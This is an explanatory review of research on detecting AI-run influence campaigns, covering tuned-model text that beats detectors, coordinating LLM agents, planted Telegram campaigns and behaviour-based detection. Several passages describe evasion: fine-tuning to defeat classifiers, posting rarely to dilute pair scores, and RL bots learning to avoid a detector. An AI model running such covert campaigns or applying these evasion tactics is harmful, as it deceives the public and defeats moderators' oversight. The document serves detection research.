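A campaign that runs a language model on a private computer leaves no prompts with an AI company, so investigators have to find it through its accounts. Researchers can't measure from real cases how often this works, because nobody has a list of the AI-run accounts that went undetected. They have therefore built test campaigns, in simulations or in stored data, where they know which accounts are part of the campaign.

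### Text from tuned models

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, used four models from OpenAI and Meta to generate 505,159 English posts in the style of X on 11 disputed subjects, such as abortion and Brexit. They used the models both in their ordinary versions and after further training, or tuning, on real tweets. They compared the generated posts with 11,000 tweets that people wrote before March 2022. The table gives the share of posts that each judge classified correctly in the tests on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Guessing would score about 50%.

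| Judge | Ordinary GPT-4o | GPT-4o tuned on real posts |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on posts from the same model | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, without any adjustment | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The 71.6% is optimistic, because a defender would need thousands of labelled posts from the operator's private model to reach it. Classifiers trained only on posts from ordinary models scored between 50% and 56% on posts from tuned ones. Training on posts from a close relative of the tuned model also lowered accuracy. For one small Meta model, it fell from 86.4% to 78.2% when the training posts came from a version tuned on more of the same tweets.

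The study covers only short English posts, and detectors may do better on platforms where people write at length. Korean comments are even shorter than tweets, so XDAC and similar detectors could well lose accuracy in the same way. Dawkins and colleagues recommend combining text with evidence about accounts and their connections.

### What varied wording leaves behind

Even if a model gives every account its own phrasing, somebody still has to control the accounts, and the accounts have to push the same message by the same deadline in the places where the intended readers are.

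Accounts that repeatedly comment on the same articles can reveal coordination, however differently they write. As an invented example, suppose a news portal publishes 1,000 articles a day and each commenter writes under five of them. Two people who choose articles at random will comment on the same one an average of 0.025 times a day (5 × 5 ÷ 1,000), or less than once a month. Two accounts that an operator sends to the same five articles every day will overlap 150 times a month. Real readers crowd onto a few popular articles, so their overlap is higher than chance, but very few pairs of strangers would come near 150.

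Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, say that detection generally relies on similarities between accounts that independent people would be unlikely to produce. They warn that AI agents could reduce these similarities by posting at irregular times and adapting to each community. In the example, two accounts that rarely visit the same article would overlap no more than strangers do, so comparing them would not reveal that they were coordinated.

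Posting rarely enough to go unnoticed takes many accounts, though. If each account writes one campaign comment a week, 1,000 comments a day take 7,000 accounts. Outsiders may see no pattern, but the platform can still check how those accounts were registered and where they log in. The operator may also have a boss who counts comments, as the NIS agents did, and who would want more than one a week from each account.

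A quiet campaign might still change opinion. In the simulations reported in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), adding 80 AI agents that argued against one side raised the share of opponents by 12.5% on abortion and 33.2% on capitalism, although each message looked like an ordinary user's. The researchers could measure the change by running the same discussion without the agents. On a real platform the discussion happens only once, and investigators cannot tell from a change in opinion which accounts caused it.

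### Agents with a shared goal

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether AI agents produce patterns of coordination without a person directing each move. The study simulated a platform like X with 50 agents. Ten had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users, half sympathetic to the campaign's side and half opposed.

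The ten campaign agents worked under three conditions. In the first, they knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they knew both and held a private discussion every five rounds to review their results and agree on tactics. The researchers ran three simulations of each condition, each lasting 50 rounds.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Regular discussions | Ordinary agents |
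|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Campaign agents' comments that went to teammates | 48% | 63% | 65% | – |
| Possible links between teammates that existed | 74% | 89% | 89% | – |
| Similarity of posts, out of 1 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in re-shared posts, out of 1 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Ten agents can form 90 one-way links, so the increase in the third row is from about 67 links to 80. In the last row, two agents that each re-shared ten posts, three of them the same, would score about 0.3 if every post counted equally.

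Orlando and colleagues emphasise that knowing the teammates' names produced nearly as much coordination as holding discussions. This is less surprising than it sounds because, according to the appendix, the prompt that named the teammates also explicitly told the agents to coordinate. The main text, however, says they received no explicit coordination guidelines.

The first column matters more for detection. Agents that did not know who their teammates were still re-shared them 82% of the time, compared with 18% if they had picked accounts at random (9 of the 49 others). A shared goal was therefore enough to make them stand out. But real supporters of a candidate also share a goal. The figures for ordinary agents combine the 20 sympathisers with the 20 opponents, so we can't tell from them whether the campaign agents looked different from sincere fans.

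Ordinary agents also responded somewhat more when the campaign agents coordinated better. They re-shared each campaign post 0.75 times on average when the campaign agents knew only the goal and 1.19 times when the campaign agents held discussions, but they did not comment more.

The simulation is small, and all its agents ran on one model, Llama 3.3. Nobody ran a detector on the results. The agents had no instructions to look independent, and a real operator may take more care to hide the coordination.

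### Planted campaigns on Telegram

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested detectors. They collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels posted between March and August 2025, a period that included the war between Israel and Iran. They then had a language model write posts for invented channels and added these posts to the collected data without publishing them on Telegram.

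Antonakaki and Ioannidis designed 20 campaigns of 5 to 20 invented channels and generated each campaign three times. Each channel published ten ordinary posts a day in the style of a real channel, plus four posts a day, or one in the quietest campaigns, that promoted a fictional story, such as a rumour about a new humanitarian corridor.

The detectors looked for pairs of channels with matching messages and allowed for how much each channel posted:

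pair score = matching messages ÷ √(posts by channel A × posts by channel B)

A channel's own score was the sum of its five highest pair scores. When matches were not divided by the number of posts, large news channels ranked highest because they all report the same events. Suppose two news channels each publish 2,000 posts in two weeks and 200 match, giving a pair score of 0.10. Two campaign channels that each publish 196 posts, including 56 matching campaign posts, score 0.29. If they cut their campaign posts from four a day to one, each publishes 154 posts, of which 14 match, and their score falls to 0.09, below that of the news channels.

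The table shows how well each detector separated campaign channels from real ones, measured by AUC (50% is guessing).

| Detector | Best results | Worst results |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 100% when channels copied one text | 36–53% when each had its own wording |
| Shared links | 100% when posts carried the same link | No better than guessing without one |
| Timing | 95–97% when channels posted within five minutes | 42–54% when they posted hours apart |
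| Similar words | 86–93% for reworded stories with distinctive names | 63% for a campaign of five channels |
| Similar meaning | 100% for every campaign with four posts a day | 87–94% for campaigns with one post a day |

The detector that looks for similar meaning works much like the one DFRLab used in Armenia. Its model represents a sentence and its translation similarly, so the detector also found campaigns in which half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. This supports the idea that a campaign can vary its wording only so much before its message changes.

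Despite its 87–94% for quiet campaigns, the detector would be of little practical use against them. On average, at most one of the ten highest-scoring channels belonged to the campaign, because real channels that echo one another scored higher. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the real ones. With ten campaign channels among 195 real ones, that is 8 correct flags and about 32 wrong ones. For the louder campaigns, it wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of real channels, fewer than one on average.

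As with machine-written comments on Naver, precision falls further when the targets are rarer. The same error rate would produce 1,660 wrong flags among 10,000 real channels.

The planted campaigns may have been easier or harder to find than real ones. The invented channels had only two weeks of history, whereas real operations often use old accounts. Nobody adjusted the campaigns after seeing what the detectors caught. The channels' ordinary posts mostly reacted to headlines from Russian state media, which may have made the channels unusually similar.

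### How an account's behaviour changes

In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) looked at how regularly accounts behaved rather than what they wrote. They turned each account's history into a string of symbols, with T for a post, r for a re-share, p for a reply and dots for long pauses. An account that replied, paused, posted, paused again and then re-shared something became "p.T.r". A second string recorded whether each post contained text, links, hashtags, images or mentions.

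They cut each string into pieces, for example at every pause longer than an hour, and measured how much each piece differed from earlier activity. Here is a simplified example that compares only the number of each action:

| Session | Posts | Re-shares | Replies | Distance from the previous session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

A distance of 0 means the mix of actions stayed the same between sessions, and 1 means the sessions had no action in common. Most human accounts fall between 0.1 and 0.3, because people's behaviour varies somewhat from day to day. Bots are often near 0 or 1. Accounts in the same campaign tend to resemble one another, although campaigns differ. Ariyarathne and colleagues summarised each account in 20 numbers that describe how often small and large changes occurred, then classified it by its nearest neighbours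 among accounts with known labels.

The experiments tested the method on two datasets, each with equal numbers of coordinated accounts and other users. One included accounts from the fox8 botnet, which used ChatGPT, and the other included accounts from 32 state-linked campaigns that Twitter had identified.

| Method | F1, fox8 | F1, average of 32 state campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Change in behaviour | 94% | 88% |
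| Re-sharing the same posts | 99% | 53% |
| Posting at the same times | 99% | 76% |
| Using the same hashtags | 34% | 56% |

Fox8 is the best evidence here that signs of coordination can still expose accounts when a model writes their posts, because it was a real network. Matching re-shares and posting times identified almost all of its accounts, although machine-text detectors had failed on them. But its operators were careless, and a better-run network might be harder to find.

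The state campaigns are less informative about AI, since the data predate Twitter's renaming as X in 2023 and some of these campaigns employed people. The method also classified each account using the labels of all the others in the same campaign, so the 88% measures how well investigators could complete a nearly finished list. Finding a new campaign would be harder because no accounts would be labelled yet. Many of the ordinary accounts posted irregularly in the periods studied, and the method may have learned partly to recognise that.

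The rival methods' averages overstate how well they did on the state campaigns. On nine of the 32 campaigns, the hashtag method scored 67%, about what it would get by flagging every account.

In a separate test with 32,056 bots and 42,773 human accounts, the behaviour-change method scored 86%. Botometer, an established tool that uses more than 1,000 features, scored 92%. Botometer is therefore more accurate for ordinary bots, but the behaviour-change method doesn't depend on wording and applies to both bots and coordinated campaigns.

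### Genuine movements look coordinated too

Every coordination detector also has to account for people who act together honestly. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) treats coordination and inauthenticity as separate properties. For example, activists who agree to post at noon are coordinated but authentic, while a troll with a single fake account is inauthentic but not coordinated. Researchers have been good at detecting coordination but have had only limited success in telling whether it is honest.

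*Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) identified 11 coordinated groups, some of which linked openly to known organisations. It concludes that its signals cannot definitively separate manipulation from legitimate collective action. Tone did not help either, because the group with the most toxic posts made no misleading claims, while one that presented itself as a fact-checker published five misleading posts in calm language.

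*Structure and Context of Retweet Coordination in the 2022 U.S. Midterm Elections* (2025) points out that people with the same politics follow the same accounts and re-share the same posts. A detector that flags only extremely similar accounts avoids flagging most of these people, but it also misses some campaign accounts.

In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) study accounts with very similar activity around the 2019 British election. They call these accounts "coordinated" but not "inauthentic", because their data cannot show whether the accounts were genuine. They use "inauthentic" only for state campaigns that a platform had verified.

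In the *TeleTwin* experiment, the detectors also wrongly flagged some political groups more than others. At the 16.6% false positive rate needed to detect the quiet campaign, the detector that compares meaning flagged 27% of the channels close to Iran's position, 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. The detector that compares words flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the June war. The flagged channels had usually just relayed the same news agencies or echoed outlets on their own side. Some groups contain very few channels, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but a platform that removed accounts on this evidence would silence some communities much more than others.

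### How far simulations can stand in for real campaigns

Simulations can be very large without being realistic. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents. In the main experiments, 1,000 campaign agents tried to influence 10,000 simulated civilians, and the researchers compared each run with an identical one without a campaign. The civilians' trust in public institutions fell 0.336 points more on a ten-point scale when there was a campaign.

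That number follows partly from the researchers' assumptions. A language model judged how persuasive each post was, and a fixed formula converted its judgement, the civilian's trust in the source and several other factors into a change of opinion. Olejnik and colleagues say the results do not estimate real-world persuasion and depend on the model. The simulation is more useful for recording which agent saw which post, and when. Outsiders rarely have this information about a real campaign.

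Researchers can also plant bots among real people. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses a five-day experiment on a test platform with 80 bots that had learned by trial and error to gain influence while avoiding a detector. Participants reported accounts they suspected, and combining their reports with software predictions worked better than using either alone.

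Native English speakers achieved an F1 of 52%, compared with 15% for other participants, perhaps because the bots discussed American politics. Of the 225 people recruited, only 86 actively participated and 32 did so every day, so results for subgroups are uncertain. For example, participants with a master's degree or higher scored 7% and the others scored 54%, but there were only 14 of the others. People also behave differently when they are paid to spend half an hour a day on a site and asked to look for bots.

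Antonakaki and Ioannidis are among the few researchers who have checked their simulation against real data. Besides planting campaigns in real data, they built a simulated Telegram in which a language model wrote the posts of 100 real channels. The model learned from the channels' posts up to May 2025, then generated posts for June to August. The simulated channels followed daily changes in attention to the conflict quite well, with a correlation of 0.86 with the real figures, compared with 0.64 for a simple model that posts more whenever official sources do. But on the first day of the June war, real posting about the conflict rose to 10.6 times its level of the previous week, while simulated posting rose to only 2.2 times.

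Every detector failed when researchers planted campaigns in a simulated Telegram. The detector that looks for posts with similar meanings had found all the loud campaigns in the real data, but in the simulation its AUC was only 57–61%. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it had to flag more than half of the ordinary ones. The main cause was that the simulated channels all reacted to the same news in the same model's style, though the campaign channels also published more ordinary posts than in the earlier test. The detector scored a typical ordinary channel in the simulation as about 40 times as coordinated as a real one.

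Some simulated channels also repeated the campaign's story after seeing it, and the detector then flagged many of them as members. On a real platform, those would be people the campaign had persuaded.

A detector's score in a purely simulated network may therefore be far too low, or too high if the ordinary agents are more varied than real people. Experiments that add campaigns to real data avoid this problem for now, but if many real users start to write posts with the same few chatbots, genuine discussion could also become more uniform, and campaigns would be harder to detect by comparing what posts mean.
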